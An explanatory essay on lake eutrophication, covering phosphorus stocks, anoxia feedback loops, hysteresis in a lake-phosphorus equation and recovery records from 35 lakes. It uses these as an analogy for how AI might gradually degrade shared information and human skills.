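# Slow damage, sudden collapse and delayed recovery: lake eutrophication as a model for AI's effects on shared information and skills

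## How nutrients build up in a lake, and what happens when it loses its oxygen

Artificial intelligence (AI) may damage things that many people share, such as reliable public information and human skills. Much of this damage would probably be slow. For example, the web might gain a few more false pages each month, and slightly fewer people might be able to do a task unaided. If people then used less AI, or used it differently, would the information and skills recover?

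Ecologists have faced the same question in lakes since the mid-twentieth century. Eutrophication is the enrichment of water with nutrients, mainly phosphorus and nitrogen, which feeds excessive growth of algae. The water turns green and murky, fish suffocate, and toxic blooms become more common. Many lakes took in nutrients for decades with little visible change and then deteriorated quickly. After the inflow of nutrients fell, some cleared within a few years and others stayed green for decades. Much of the difference depends on how much old pollution a lake has stored and whether its damaged condition sustains itself.

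### The path of phosphorus

Phosphorus matters more than nitrogen in most lakes, because some algae-like bacteria can take nitrogen from the air but not phosphorus. In 1973 researchers in Ontario divided a lake in two with a curtain and added carbon and nitrogen to both halves, but phosphorus to only one. Only that half developed a large bloom. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, concluded from whole-lake experiments and case histories that cutting phosphorus input is the only method proven to work.

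Loading is the rate at which a nutrient enters a lake from outside and, by extension, the rate of any outside pressure on a system. The amounts can be small. Lake Veluwe, a shallow Dutch lake created by a land reclamation in 1957, received more than 3 grams of phosphorus per square metre per year until 1979, when managers cut the loading to about 1 gram (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*).

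Sewage carries phosphorus into lakes through pipes. Better treatment plants and phosphorus-free detergents have reduced that source considerably, according to *Shifting regional development scenarios amplify legacy phosphorus threats to water quality*. Phosphorus from farms arrives more slowly and is harder to stop. Farmers often apply more phosphorus in fertiliser and manure than their crops remove, partly as insurance against a poor harvest. Soil can bind only a limited amount of the surplus, and as it nears that limit, more phosphorus stays dissolved in the soil water and can leach away. Erosion also carries the soil itself into streams. *Phosphorus availability and leaching losses in annual and perennial cropping systems* calls the accumulated surplus "legacy P", some of which keeps leaking for years to decades after farmers stop applying too much.

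This surplus is a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time. The farm soils around Lake Mendota in Wisconsin hold a very large one. Only a little of it washes into the lake each year, but that is enough to feed heavy algal growth. A ban on new fertiliser would stop the stock from growing but would not at first reduce the phosphorus already in the ground.

Algae take up phosphorus from the lake water and pass it to the animals that eat them. Some phosphorus leaves through the outflow, but much of the rest sinks with dead organisms and settles in the sediment, forming a second stock of phosphorus. As long as the sediment takes in more than it releases, it keeps part of the pollution out of the water, which is one reason a lake can receive nutrients for years and still look healthy.

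### The loss of oxygen in deep lakes

In summer the sun warms the surface of a deep lake. Warm water is lighter than cold, so it floats on top, and the lake separates into layers that hardly mix. The cold bottom layer has no contact with the air, so most of its oxygen for the season is what it held when the layers formed.

Dead algae sink into this layer, where bacteria consume oxygen as they decompose them. If the amount of algae is moderate, some oxygen remains until autumn, when the surface cools and the whole lake mixes again, but a large amount uses up the oxygen before then. This absence of dissolved oxygen, called anoxia, changes the chemistry of the lake bed.

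Much of the phosphorus in lake sediment is bound to iron. Sondergaard, Jensen and Jeppesen (2001), in *Retention and Internal Loading of Phosphorus in Shallow, Eutrophic Lakes*, list iron-bound phosphorus and phosphorus in loosely held organic matter among the major forms in most lake sediments. The iron holds phosphate in solid particles until the oxygen runs out, then changes to a soluble form and releases the phosphate into the water. In measurements cited by *Trophic degradation predispositions and intensity in a high-flow, silted reservoir*, sediment released 4 to 13 times as much phosphorus without oxygen as with it.

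Ecologists call the release of phosphorus from a lake's sediment into the water internal loading. Some of this phosphorus reaches the sunlit surface during the summer, and more arrives when the layers merge in autumn. There it feeds new algae, which die, sink and use up more oxygen. Anoxia in one year can therefore make anoxia worse the next year, even if the amount of phosphorus entering from outside doesn't increase.

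Lake scientists have long been familiar with each step in this loop, but few had tested them all together. In *Anoxia begets anoxia*, Lewis, Lau and colleagues (2023) assembled records from 656 temperate lakes and reservoirs in 18 countries, with a median of 30 years of data per lake. They tested in turn the links from anoxia to phosphorus in the bottom water, from bottom-water phosphorus to surface phosphorus, from surface phosphorus to algae, from algae to the rate of oxygen consumption, and from oxygen consumption back to anoxia. The data supported every link, though some were stronger in certain lakes. For example, oxygen consumption had more influence on the extent of anoxia in deep lakes. The evidence is correlational, and they had no usable records of how much nutrient entered each lake, so they could not cleanly separate the loop from changes in outside supply.

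Lake Piburg, a small mountain lake in Austria, comes closer to making that separation. Fertiliser and bathers had enriched it by the early 1960s, and in 1970 managers installed a pipe to siphon phosphorus-rich water from the bottom. Weniger and Sommaruga (2025), in *Fifty-Year Trends Reveal Reversal from Recovery to Re-eutrophication and Reinforced Anoxia*, found that phosphorus in the deep water fell until 1996, then began to rise again. Between 1997 and 2022, an index combining the extent and duration of anoxia rose from 76 to 232 days a year. Phosphorus in the inflowing stream declined over the same decades, so the stream cannot explain the reversal.

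The loop is only part of the explanation. A warmer climate lengthened the season in which the lake stays layered, which gave the bottom water more time to run out of oxygen. The loop should also have raised the rate of oxygen consumption, but the rate stayed about the same. Weniger and Sommaruga point to another process. When oxygen is gone, microbes break down dead matter with nitrate and sulfate instead, which produces substances such as methane, ammonium and sulfide. These build up at the lake bottom along with phosphorus, and when oxygen returns, they react with it and use up part of the new supply.

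### Murky water in shallow lakes

Shallow lakes can mix from top to bottom at any time of year, so long-lasting layers rarely form. They have a different feedback loop, which depends on light and plants.

In a clear shallow lake, plants grow on much of the bed. They hold the mud in place, take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, and shelter zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that graze on algae. If the water becomes too murky, the plants get too little light and disappear. Waves then stir up the bare mud, as do fish such as bream and carp when they root in it for food. Fish eat most of the zooplankton, which have lost their shelter, and the algae multiply. The mud and algae make the water murkier still, which keeps the plants from returning. Scheffer (2001) gives a compact account of this mechanism in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*.

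In *Alternative Equilibria in Shallow Lakes*, Scheffer, Hosper and colleagues (1993) present data in which shallow Danish lakes with dense plant cover tend to have clearer water than others with similar phosphorus levels. They expect the loop to matter only in shallow lakes of fairly even depth. In a steep-sided lake, plants occupy a narrow rim and have little effect on the water in the middle.

Global Tipping Points' *Freshwater ecosystems* (2023) likewise lists the loss of oxygen and the loss of plants as distinct feedbacks. The two can occur together in shallow lakes, which also store phosphorus in their mud. *Phosphorus storage and release dynamics in an oxbow lake* documents the release of this phosphorus at low oxygen in a lake on the Mississippi floodplain. But the two feedbacks need different remedies. Adding iron or aluminium compounds to the sediment binds phosphorus and reduces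 its release into the water, but does not by itself restore lost plants.

The gravel pits at Great Linford in England show how strongly a shallow lake's past can determine its present state. Workers dug 14 pits there over about 40 years, some dry and some under water. Wet digging filled the new lakes with fine silt, and decades later those lakes were still murky and had no plants, while the dry-dug lakes were clear and full of plants. In 1987, managers removed part of the fish stock from a murky lake that was then 25 years old. The water cleared, large weed beds grew, and the lake was still clear six years later, when Scheffer and colleagues wrote about it.

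The pits illustrate alternative stable states, two or more lasting conditions that are possible under the same outside pressure. A single disturbance moved one lake from murky to clear, and it stayed clear without further help. But six years is a short time for a lake, and according to the 1993 paper, other explanations may exist in any particular case.

### Thresholds, delays and permanent damage

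*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes three ways a lake might respond if its phosphorus supply rose very slowly and then fell just as slowly. Its condition might worsen in step with the supply. It might hold up for a while and then worsen steeply around a certain level of supply, but recover around that same level as the supply falls, so a sharp decline can still be followed by an easy recovery. Or it might collapse at one level and recover only at a much lower one.

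The last case has two thresholds. The collapse threshold, also called a tipping point, is the level of pressure above which the good state can no longer sustain itself. The recovery threshold is the level to which pressure must fall before a collapsed system returns to the good state unaided. Hysteresis is a gap between the two, which makes the lake's state depend on its history as well as on the present pressure.

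Some of the clearest field measurements of such a gap come from Lake Veluwe. Its plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when the phosphorus concentration in its water rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and came back only when it fell below 0.10. At 0.15 milligrams per litre, the water could have been clear if phosphorus was still rising but murky if it was falling.

Chance events matter a great deal inside the gap. Gradual changes in the farmland around Lake Apopka in Florida had made the lake vulnerable, but a hurricane in 1947 probably set off the collapse of its water quality by destroying the plants. The earlier loss of resilience was less visible than the storm and attracted less attention.

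Hysteresis is easy to confuse with lag, in which a lake recovers slowly once the pressure is cut but there is no gap between the thresholds for collapse and recovery. Müggelsee, a lake in Berlin, benefited from better wastewater treatment from 1989 onwards. For more than two decades it had clear water in spring, murky water in late summer and only sparse plants. *Response of Submerged Macrophyte Communities to External and Internal Restoration Measures* (Hilt, Alirangues Nuñez and colleagues, 2018) dates the lake's stable clear condition from 2014.

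A lake may take 25 years to recover simply because its sediment takes that long to release its old phosphorus, so the delay alone is not evidence of hysteresis. Sondergaard and colleagues report that such releases can continue for decades and appear to decline progressively as recovery proceeds, as one would expect from a store that is emptying. If this explains the delay, the lake clears when the phosphorus in its water returns to the level at which it first turned cloudy, and nobody has to do anything beyond keeping the supply of new phosphorus low.

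Lake Veluwe is better evidence because this explanation doesn't fit it. Phosphorus and algae dropped promptly after phosphorus inputs were cut in 1979, but the water stayed murky. Ibelings and colleagues attribute this mainly to mud that wind and bream kept stirring up, and rank internal loading as less important. Clear water spread across the whole lake only in the mid-1990s, after commercial fishing had greatly reduced the bream population. The researchers add that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect.

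In deep lakes, a lag is harder to distinguish from hysteresis because phosphorus in the water is part of the feedback loop. Internal loading produces a lag if the sediment loses more phosphorus each year than it regains. It can produce hysteresis if the algae it feeds keep the bottom water free of oxygen and return enough phosphorus to the sediment to continue the cycle. A few years of observation may not be enough to tell the two apart, since the lake may look equally green in both cases.

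Early improvement can also make a lake's recovery look faster than it is. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) described simulations in which drastic cuts in phosphorus made Lake Mendota's water clearer right away, but heavy algal growth and oxygen-starved zones persisted for decades while the amount of phosphorus entering the lake continued to fall.

Damage is irreversible, in the sense used here, if it remains even when the outside pressure falls to zero, unless something else also changes. Lake Mendota is an example when the surrounding farmland is included. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005) reports on a model by the lake ecologist Stephen Carpenter, who concluded that eutrophication fed by enriched farmland cannot be undone unless people manage the soil very differently. Even if phosphorus imports ended, erosion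 would keep carrying enriched soil into the lake. Strictly speaking, a recovery that takes a thousand years is a very long lag. The difference hardly matters to anyone deciding what to do about the lake, because stopping the imports is not enough and somebody must also keep the soil out of the water.

Scheffer and colleagues caution in their 2001 review that neither a sudden change nor a self-reinforcing loop proves that a lake has alternative stable states, because a weak loop may only make a smooth response steeper. Researchers still disagree about how many lakes have such states.

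AI puts pressure on different stocks. One is the public record of text, images and data, along with people's trust in it. AI-generated material can build up in that record much as phosphorus builds up in sediment. Another is the people who write and check public knowledge, and the income that pays for their work, both of which can run down. A third is human skill, which fades without practice and which a profession loses for longer if it stops training beginners. Whether reducing the pressure would restore any of these stocks depends on how long the old damage lasts, and on whether a depleted stock can rebuild itself or keeps shrinking.

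## When cutting pollution restores a lake and when it does not: the equations

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, used a short equation to sort eutrophic lakes into three types by how they respond when only phosphorus input is reduced. Reversible lakes recover immediately and in proportion to the cut. Hysteretic lakes recover only if the cut is extreme and lasts for some time. No cut in input is enough to restore irreversible lakes, so managers must also change something else.

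### The equation and its terms

The equation follows one quantity, P, the amount of phosphorus in the lake's water:

dP/dt = l − sP + r P^q / (m^q + P^q)

The left side is the rate at which P changes over time. On the right, l is the loading from outside.

The second term, sP, is the loss of phosphorus from the water, which is proportional to the amount present. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (2023) attributes this loss to settling, outflow and uptake by other living things.

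The last term is recycling, or internal loading. It is small when P is low, rises steeply as P approaches m, where it reaches half its maximum, r, and then levels off towards r. The exponent q sets how steep the rise is. This S-shaped curve represents the combined effect of oxygen, iron and algae, which the equation does not include separately.

Without recycling, phosphorus would settle at P = l/s, where loading equals loss, so halving the loading would halve the phosphorus. *Network resilience* (2020) notes that a general version of the equation also has a single resting level when r is zero, and therefore no hysteresis.

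Five constants are awkward to handle, but rescaling reduces them to two. Set q = 2, measure phosphorus in multiples of m, so that x = P/m, and measure time in units of m/r, which is how long recycling at its maximum rate would take to add an amount m. The equation becomes

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

where a = l/r is the scaled loading and b = sm/r is the scaled rate of loss. A high b means that the lake gets rid of phosphorus quickly compared with the rate at which its sediment can return it.

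### Where the three classes come from

The lake is at rest when dx/dt is zero, which means that

a = bx − x²/(1 + x²)

This gives the loading needed to hold the lake at each level of phosphorus. If the right side always rises with x, each loading has exactly one resting level, and the lake follows the same smooth path as loading rises and falls. If the right side rises, falls and rises again, some loadings have three resting levels. The lowest, a clear lake, and the highest, a murky one, are both stable. The middle one is unstable, so a lake slightly below it drifts down to the clear state and one slightly above it drifts up to the murky state.

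The curve's slope is b − 2x/(1 + x²)², so the curve falls wherever the subtracted term is larger than b. That term is the slope of the recycling curve, and its maximum is 3√3/8, or about 0.65, at x = 1/√3, or about 0.58. If b is above 0.65, loss always grows faster than recycling as phosphorus rises, and the lake is reversible. If b is below 0.65, recycling grows faster than loss over some range of x, which creates the gap between the collapse and recovery thresholds.

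A lake is irreversible if it can stay murky even when the loading is zero. At zero loading, one resting level is x = 0, a lake with no phosphorus. Any other resting level must satisfy b = x/(1 + x²), and the right side of that equation has a maximum of 0.5, at x = 1. If b is above 0.5, x = 0 is therefore the only resting level, and a lake cut off from all outside phosphorus must clear. If b is 0.5 or less, recycling alone can replace all the phosphorus the lake loses, and a lake that has become murky stays murky.

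For q = 2, lakes are reversible above 0.65, hysteretic between 0.5 and 0.65, and irreversible at or below 0.5. The hysteretic band is narrow, so a modest change in how a lake stores or flushes phosphorus can move the lake from one class to another.

### Three lakes compared

The table compares three lakes that differ only in b. In each lake, the loading rises slowly from a low level until the lake collapses, if it ever does, and then slowly falls.

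| | b = 0.70 | b = 0.52 | b = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | reversible | hysteretic | irreversible |
| Phosphorus (x) at a loading of 0.03, before any collapse | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Collapse threshold (a) | none | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| Phosphorus just before and after collapse | no jump | 0.31 and 1.44 | 0.28 and 1.65 |
| Recovery threshold (a) | none | 0.020 | none |
| Phosphorus if loading then falls to zero | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

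The lake with b = 0.70 has no jump, but raising its loading by about a fifth, from 0.142 to 0.170, doubles its phosphorus from 0.4 to 0.8. Someone watching could easily mistake this steep rise for a collapse. Only lowering the loading reveals the difference, because the phosphorus returns to 0.4 when the loading returns to 0.142.

With b = 0.52, the clear state disappears at a loading of about 0.074, and phosphorus rises more than fourfold. Cutting the loading back to 0.07 or even 0.03 doesn't restore the clear state. The lake stays murky until the loading falls below about 0.020, roughly a quarter of the level at which it collapsed. Phosphorus then drops from 0.96 to 0.04.

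The lake with b = 0.48 collapses at a similar loading, about 0.062. Its recovery threshold would be −0.020, but loading cannot be negative, so even with no loading, the collapsed lake's phosphorus settles at 1.33.

Before they collapse, the second and third lakes look almost the same. At a loading of 0.03, their phosphorus levels differ by about a tenth, and their collapse thresholds are close together. But after a collapse, a large enough cut in pollution will eventually restore one of them, while no cut will restore the other. It is therefore hard to tell from a clear lake's present condition whether damage to it could be undone.

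The equation also shows two ways managers could restore the third lake. At zero loading, its unstable point is at x = 0.75. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* calls this level the critical phosphorus threshold, beyond which a lake of this kind is irreversibly eutrophic. If managers stopped the loading and removed a little under half of the phosphorus in the water at once, the lake would clear the rest by itself. Alternatively, they could reduce the maximum recycling rate by about 8 per cent, for example by binding phosphorus in the sediment. This would raise b from 0.48 to 0.52 and make the lake hysteretic, so a deep cut in loading would be enough to restore it.

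### Crossing the threshold for a short time

After its loading passes the collapse threshold, a lake takes time to reach the murky state because phosphorus builds up gradually. If the loading falls again while phosphorus is still below the unstable point, the lake returns to the clear state.

In the lake with b = 0.52 and a loading of 0.05, phosphorus settles at 0.13 and the unstable point is at 0.58. If the loading jumps to 0.10, above the collapse threshold of 0.074, phosphorus starts to rise, but it takes about 13.5 time units to reach 0.58. Returning the loading to 0.05 after 12 units lets the lake recover, but doing so after 15 is too late, because phosphorus has already passed 0.58 and keeps rising to the murky state.

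A larger cut can come later and still restore the lake. If the loading falls to 0.03, the unstable point moves up to 0.75, but if it falls only to 0.07, the unstable point is at 0.40. Two lakes with the same history of pollution before the cut can therefore end up in different states if one receives a larger cut.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a general rule for such excursions. Suppose the pressure rises slowly past a threshold, peaks at a distance R above it, and falls back after spending a time t above it. The system escapes collapse if

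d × R × t² ≤ 16

The constant d depends on the system and measures how quickly it returns to its stable state after a small disturbance when the system is close to the threshold. Under this rule, an excursion four times as high can last only half as long.

Ritchie and colleagues tested the rule on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which the monsoon shuts down if the land reflects too much sunlight. In one run the reflected share exceeded the threshold by 0.02 for 11 time units, and the monsoon recovered. In another it exceeded the threshold by 0.03 for 13.3 units, and the monsoon stopped.

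The lake equation has the same kind of threshold, so the rule applies to it. For b = 0.52, d is about 2.1. A slow excursion that peaks 0.01 above the collapse threshold can last roughly 27 time units, and one that peaks 0.0025 above it can last about twice as long. The rule is an approximation for small, gradual excursions. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) found that for larger ones the permitted time shrinks faster as the height grows. The sudden jump in the earlier example fits this pattern. Raising the loading to 0.127 instead of 0.10, about twice as far above the threshold, cuts the time available from 13.5 units to about 7.4, whereas the inverse-square rule gives 9.6.

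Sometimes the push comes from another changing system rather than directly from people. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) extends the analysis to that case and derives a condition under which a fast system can be pushed temporarily past its threshold without collapsing.

Ritchie and colleagues show that random shocks can make a system collapse even if the average pressure never passes the threshold. In the lake with b = 0.52, a single storm can wash in enough phosphorus to push the water past the unstable point. This takes a pulse of about 0.45 at a loading of 0.05, but only about 0.16 at a loading of 0.07, where the lake is still clear and the loading is below the collapse threshold.

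This is one reason Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock recommend a safety margin. They calculated the phosphorus input that would bring the greatest long-run benefit, counting both the profits from polluting activities and the value of clean water. This input was usually lower when they included variable weather, policy delays or uncertainty about the lake. Since real lakes have all of these complications, they concluded that input targets should be lower than those from simpler calculations.

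How polluters respond to the lake also affects the outcome. Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2025), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, review models in which several polluters each profit from their own phosphorus loading but share the damage. If they all fix their plans in advance, the lake can end up clear or murky depending on its starting state. If they keep adjusting their loading to the water's current phosphorus level, the lake ends up clear with the same parameters, even from a murky start. This result assumes that the polluters can observe the phosphorus level and act on it.

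### How sediment changes the class of a lake

So far the sediment's capacity to release phosphorus has been constant. In reality it grows as phosphorus settles, so a second equation is needed for M, the phosphorus stored in the sediment:

dP/dt = l − (s + h)P + rM P^q / (m^q + P^q)

dM/dt = sP − ηM − rM P^q / (m^q + P^q)

The constant s now covers settling alone, h is outflow, and η is burial in sediment too deep to return phosphorus to the water. Only outflow and burial remove phosphorus permanently. Maximum recycling is now rM, so it increases with the amount of phosphorus in the sediment.

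*Time scale of resilience loss* lists a value for each constant, and Cai and colleagues report that the same values come from observations of Lake Mendota. Each year about 70 per cent of the phosphorus in the water settles and 15 per cent flows out, while burial removes only 0.1 per cent of the phosphorus in the sediment. The constant r is 0.019 per year, m is 2.4 grams per square metre, and the exponent q is 8, though Cai and colleagues use q = 2 to simplify their calculations.

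With these values and q = 2, the scaled loss rate b is about 107 divided by M, where M is in grams per square metre. The lake is reversible if the sediment holds less than about 165 grams per square metre, hysteretic between 165 and 215, and irreversible above 215. Cai and colleagues examine two sediment levels, 179, which is in the hysteretic range, and 240, which is in the irreversible range. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for Lake Mendota, whose recycling curve is much steeper.

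As decades of pollution raise M, b falls and the collapse threshold comes down, even if the loading stays the same. A lake that could once have recovered easily may therefore lose that ability while its water is still clear.

Under the second equation, a lake that the single equation classes as irreversible may instead recover after a very long lag, provided that loading falls to zero and stays there. Suppose a murky lake has 240 grams of phosphorus per square metre in its sediment and all loading stops. Recycling keeps the water murky, but each year some phosphorus leaves through the outflow and a little is lost to burial. With the exponent q = 2, the sediment phosphorus falls to 215 grams after about 35 years, and the murky state can no longer sustain itself. With q = 8, the value fitted to Lake Mendota, the murky state lasts until the sediment phosphorus falls to about 157 grams, which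 takes about a century.

At the sediment level that corresponds to b = 0.52, one time unit is about 0.6 years, so the lake in the earlier example could have withstood the higher loading for about eight years. During that time, it could have been above its collapse threshold without any sudden change that people would notice.

### Phosphorus in the soil

Loading cannot fall to zero while enriched farm soil keeps washing into the lake.

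Carpenter (2005), in *Eutrophication of aquatic ecosystems*, added the soil to the model as a third stock. Soil gains phosphorus from fertiliser, manure and weathering rock, and loses it through harvests and erosion. The eroded phosphorus becomes the lake's loading. If erosion removed one part in a thousand of the stock each year and nothing else changed, half the original surplus would still be in the ground after almost 700 years.

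The estimate that Lake Mendota would take a thousand years to recover comes from simulations with this model and assumes favourable circumstances. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that the simulations also showed the lake could shift to a far worse state, with water as bad as in the world's worst lakes, even if people stopped adding phosphorus immediately. The equations suggest that this could happen because enriched soil would keep feeding the lake, phosphorus would keep building up in the sediment, and the collapse threshold would keep falling.

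An earlier estimate for the same area is shorter. Elena Bennett, then a doctoral student, calculated that soil phosphorus around Lake Mendota would take more than 260 years to return to its 1974 level if over-fertilising ended (reported in Mattmiller, 1999). The 1974 level is an easier target to reach because farmers had already enriched the soil by then.

These time spans assume conditions that people could change. The model treats the soil as a single store and assumes that the same fraction of it washes away each year. Better erosion control would lower that fraction, and Carpenter expected it to help the most. It would protect the lake by keeping phosphorus in the fields, so it would have to continue for as long as the soil remained enriched. *Phosphorus Flow in a Watershed-Lake Ecosystem* (Reed-Andersen, Carpenter and Lathrop, 2000) compared several strategies and found that only importing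 less fertiliser phosphorus reduces the total in the system in the long run. Erosion control can reduce the loading within years, while lower imports take centuries to reduce the stock.

Carpenter also presented the results as broadly applicable to other lakes, because people everywhere release far more phosphorus to soil than weathering does. That supports applying the general mechanism to other lakes more than it supports applying the thousand-year timescale, which depends on how much phosphorus a particular landscape holds and how fast it erodes.

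Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, simulated farmers and managers responding to a lake with all three phosphorus stocks. Soil phosphorus grew slowly, sediment phosphorus went through cycles of about 200 years, and the water occasionally became heavily polluted. Farmers then switched to cleaner methods, but too late to stop the pollution, because phosphorus recycling from the sediment was already driving it.

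Even perfect information did not prevent every collapse. In one calculation, a manager who ignored random variation would have let 77 per cent of farms use phosphorus-intensive methods. Accounting for it lowered the best share to 55 per cent. But a murky state was possible above 35 per cent, so an unusually large inflow could still tip the lake into it. The manager accepted this risk because the expected profits outweighed the expected damage. These models are meant to illustrate patterns of behaviour and do not forecast what will happen to any particular lake.

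### What hysteresis requires

Damage of this kind can sustain itself only if three features are present together. The first is a stock, which here is the phosphorus that has built up in the lake. If phosphorus left the lake as soon as it arrived, the lake's condition would depend only on current loading.

A stock of phosphorus by itself only delays a lake's recovery. Enriched soil is an example, because a green lake does not put phosphorus back on the fields. The soil can still keep the lake's phosphorus above the collapse threshold while the excess drains out.

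Hysteresis also requires that, over some range, extra phosphorus in the water increases recycling by more than it increases losses. With q = 1, recycling rises quickly at first and then flattens, without an S-shape. The lake then has a single stable state at any positive loading, even though more phosphorus still causes more recycling. With q = 2, hysteresis appears when the loss rate b is below 0.65. With q = 8, it appears when b is below about 2.03, and collapse is irreversible when b is below about 0.69. A lake where recycling rises more abruptly must therefore lose phosphorus faster to avoid hysteresis.

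Removal must be weak compared with that gain. A lake that flushes quickly can be reversible even if it has the same sediment chemistry as one that flushes slowly. Managers can often change this balance by increasing the outflow, binding phosphorus in the sediment or taking it out of the lake. The same test applies to the equations economists have written for shared knowledge and for skill. A depleted stock will stay depleted after the pressure ends only if its low level causes further losses and those losses outpace whatever normally rebuilds it.

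## What happened in lakes after their nutrient supply was cut

Most lakes with long records improved after people cut the phosphorus entering them, but many took more than a decade and some did not improve at all. In the equations, cutting the input is enough to restore some lakes but not others. Field records give a rough idea of how often it is enough.

### Results from 35 lakes

*Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading* (Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues, 2005) compared 22 shallow and 13 deep lakes in Europe and North America. Scientists who studied each lake filled in a questionnaire and supplied measurements from when nutrient loading was heaviest and every five years afterwards. Most of the figures were three-year averages, which reduced the effect of unusual weather. The records covered 5 to 35 years of recovery, with a mean of about 16. In most of the lakes, managers did nothing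 except reduce the nutrients flowing in.

Summer phosphorus fell in all the deep lakes and in 76 per cent of the shallow ones. Danish lakes made up about a third of the sample, and without them the figure for shallow lakes drops to 62 per cent. Algae decreased in about 70 per cent of both shallow and deep lakes, and the water became clearer in about 80 per cent. But outside Denmark, clarity improved in only 54 per cent of the shallow lakes, which is not statistically significant.

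Jeppesen and colleagues also compared the phosphorus in each lake with the level that its inflow should produce. They used a standard formula:

P_lake = P_in / (1 + √t)

P_in is the average phosphorus concentration of the inflowing water, and t is the average time in years that water stays in the lake. If water stays for one year, the lake's phosphorus concentration should be half that of its inflow. If it stays for four years, the concentration should be a third, because more of the phosphorus has time to settle.

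For the first 5 to 10 years after the cut, most lakes had more phosphorus than the formula predicted, which suggests that their sediment was releasing it. After 10 to 15 years, most were close to the predicted level.

Slow flushing does not explain this delay. A well-mixed lake needs about three times its water residence time to wash out 95 per cent of the surplus phosphorus in its water. In Lake Veluwe, where water stays for about seven weeks, that would take only five months. Yet lakes that flushed quickly took almost as long to settle as those that flushed slowly. A plausible reason is that many fast-flushing lakes had received more pollution and therefore had more phosphorus to lose from their sediment.

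When managers reduced nitrogen inputs, nitrogen concentrations in the lake usually responded in less than five years. Microbes convert surplus nitrogen into gas, which escapes into the air and leaves much less nitrogen to build up in the sediment.

Lakes recovered quickly when people had polluted them only briefly. Schindler describes two small lakes in Ontario that researchers fertilised with phosphorus for two years at a time. Algae soon returned to near their original level after the phosphorus stopped, and the same happened when researchers repeated the treatment in one of the lakes. A lake in northern Alaska recovered only partly. Researchers fertilised half of it for six years, and when they stopped, the algae declined rapidly but the bottom water remained without oxygen.

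In most of the 35 lakes, the delayed fall in phosphorus looks like lag rather than hysteresis, since phosphorus eventually approached the level expected from the inflow. But a lake can reach that level and still be green. Phosphorus in Gundsømagle, a shallow Danish lake, fell from 1,176 to 513 micrograms per litre in ten years, but 513 is still more than ten times the level that Lake Veluwe reached.

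Plants followed no consistent pattern. In the 15 lakes with information on underwater plants, plant abundance increased in eight, stayed the same in four and decreased in three. According to the questionnaire, plants in four lakes changed differently during recovery than they had while nutrients were rising, but plants in four others, including Lake Veluwe, did not. The question covered changes in plants generally, so the answer for Lake Veluwe does not rule out the gap between thresholds measured there, but it makes the lake a less clear example of hysteresis.

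### Lakes whose phosphorus did not fall

The table shows three of the clearest successes among the 35 lakes, along with five shallow lakes where phosphorus rose or hardly changed. Concentrations are summer averages in micrograms per litre.

| Lake | Mean depth (m) | Years of recovery covered | Phosphorus at heaviest loading | Phosphorus at end of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (US) | 33 | 35 | 61 | 14 |
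| Constance (Germany, Austria, Switzerland) | 101 | 25 | 87 | 13 |
| Veluwe (Netherlands) | 1.5 | 25 | 528 | 44 |
| Müggelsee (Germany) | 4.9 | 15 | 162 | 149 |
| Võrtsjärv (Estonia) | 2.8 | 10 | 58 | 64 |
| Peipsi (Estonia, Russia) | 7.1 | 15 | 27 | 39 |
| Balaton (Hungary) | 3.1 | 15 | 98 | 136 |
| Okeechobee (US) | 2.7 | 20 | 69 | 101 |

Lake Constance was very poor in nutrients in the early twentieth century, before industry and growing towns enriched it. The surrounding countries introduced strict phosphorus controls in the early 1980s. By 2007, according to Schindler, phosphorus had fallen almost to its natural level and algae had declined in proportion, even though a warmer climate tends to make the lake more productive. Algae in Lake Washington also declined in proportion to phosphorus, over several years.

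A lake's phosphorus might not fall because people cut the loading too little, because the sediment kept supplying it, or because the climate changed. For Müggelsee, the best evidence suggests the sediment was the cause. Berlin's better wastewater treatment reduced nitrogen as well as phosphorus, and nitrate in the lake fell. Microbes in mud can use nitrate in place of oxygen, which delays the release of phosphorus. With less nitrate, the sediment released more phosphorus and recovery took longer. Müggelsee would have counted as a failure in 2005, but by 2014 it had reached its stable clear condition.

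Algae increased in the two Estonian lakes despite lower phosphorus inputs. Researchers attributed the increase in Võrtsjärv to warming, which they thought might also explain the increase in Peipsi. Warming and sediment release can also act together, because warm water speeds the release of phosphorus from the parts of the lake bed it touches.

The cause is less clear for Lake Okeechobee in Florida. The nitrogen flowing into the lake fell, and so did the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in the inflow. Phosphorus input must therefore have fallen by a smaller proportion than nitrogen, so the phosphorus cut may have been too small. Sediment may also have contributed, because wind can easily stir the bed of such a wide, shallow lake. Jeppesen and colleagues do not say which explanation is right.

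They also don't explain why Lake Balaton's phosphorus rose. Algae declined there anyway, and Schindler lists Balaton among the lakes that recovered after phosphorus control. His review appeared seven years later, so the lake may have improved further by then. But managers had also removed a large quantity of fish, so it is hard to credit the improvement to the nutrient cut alone.

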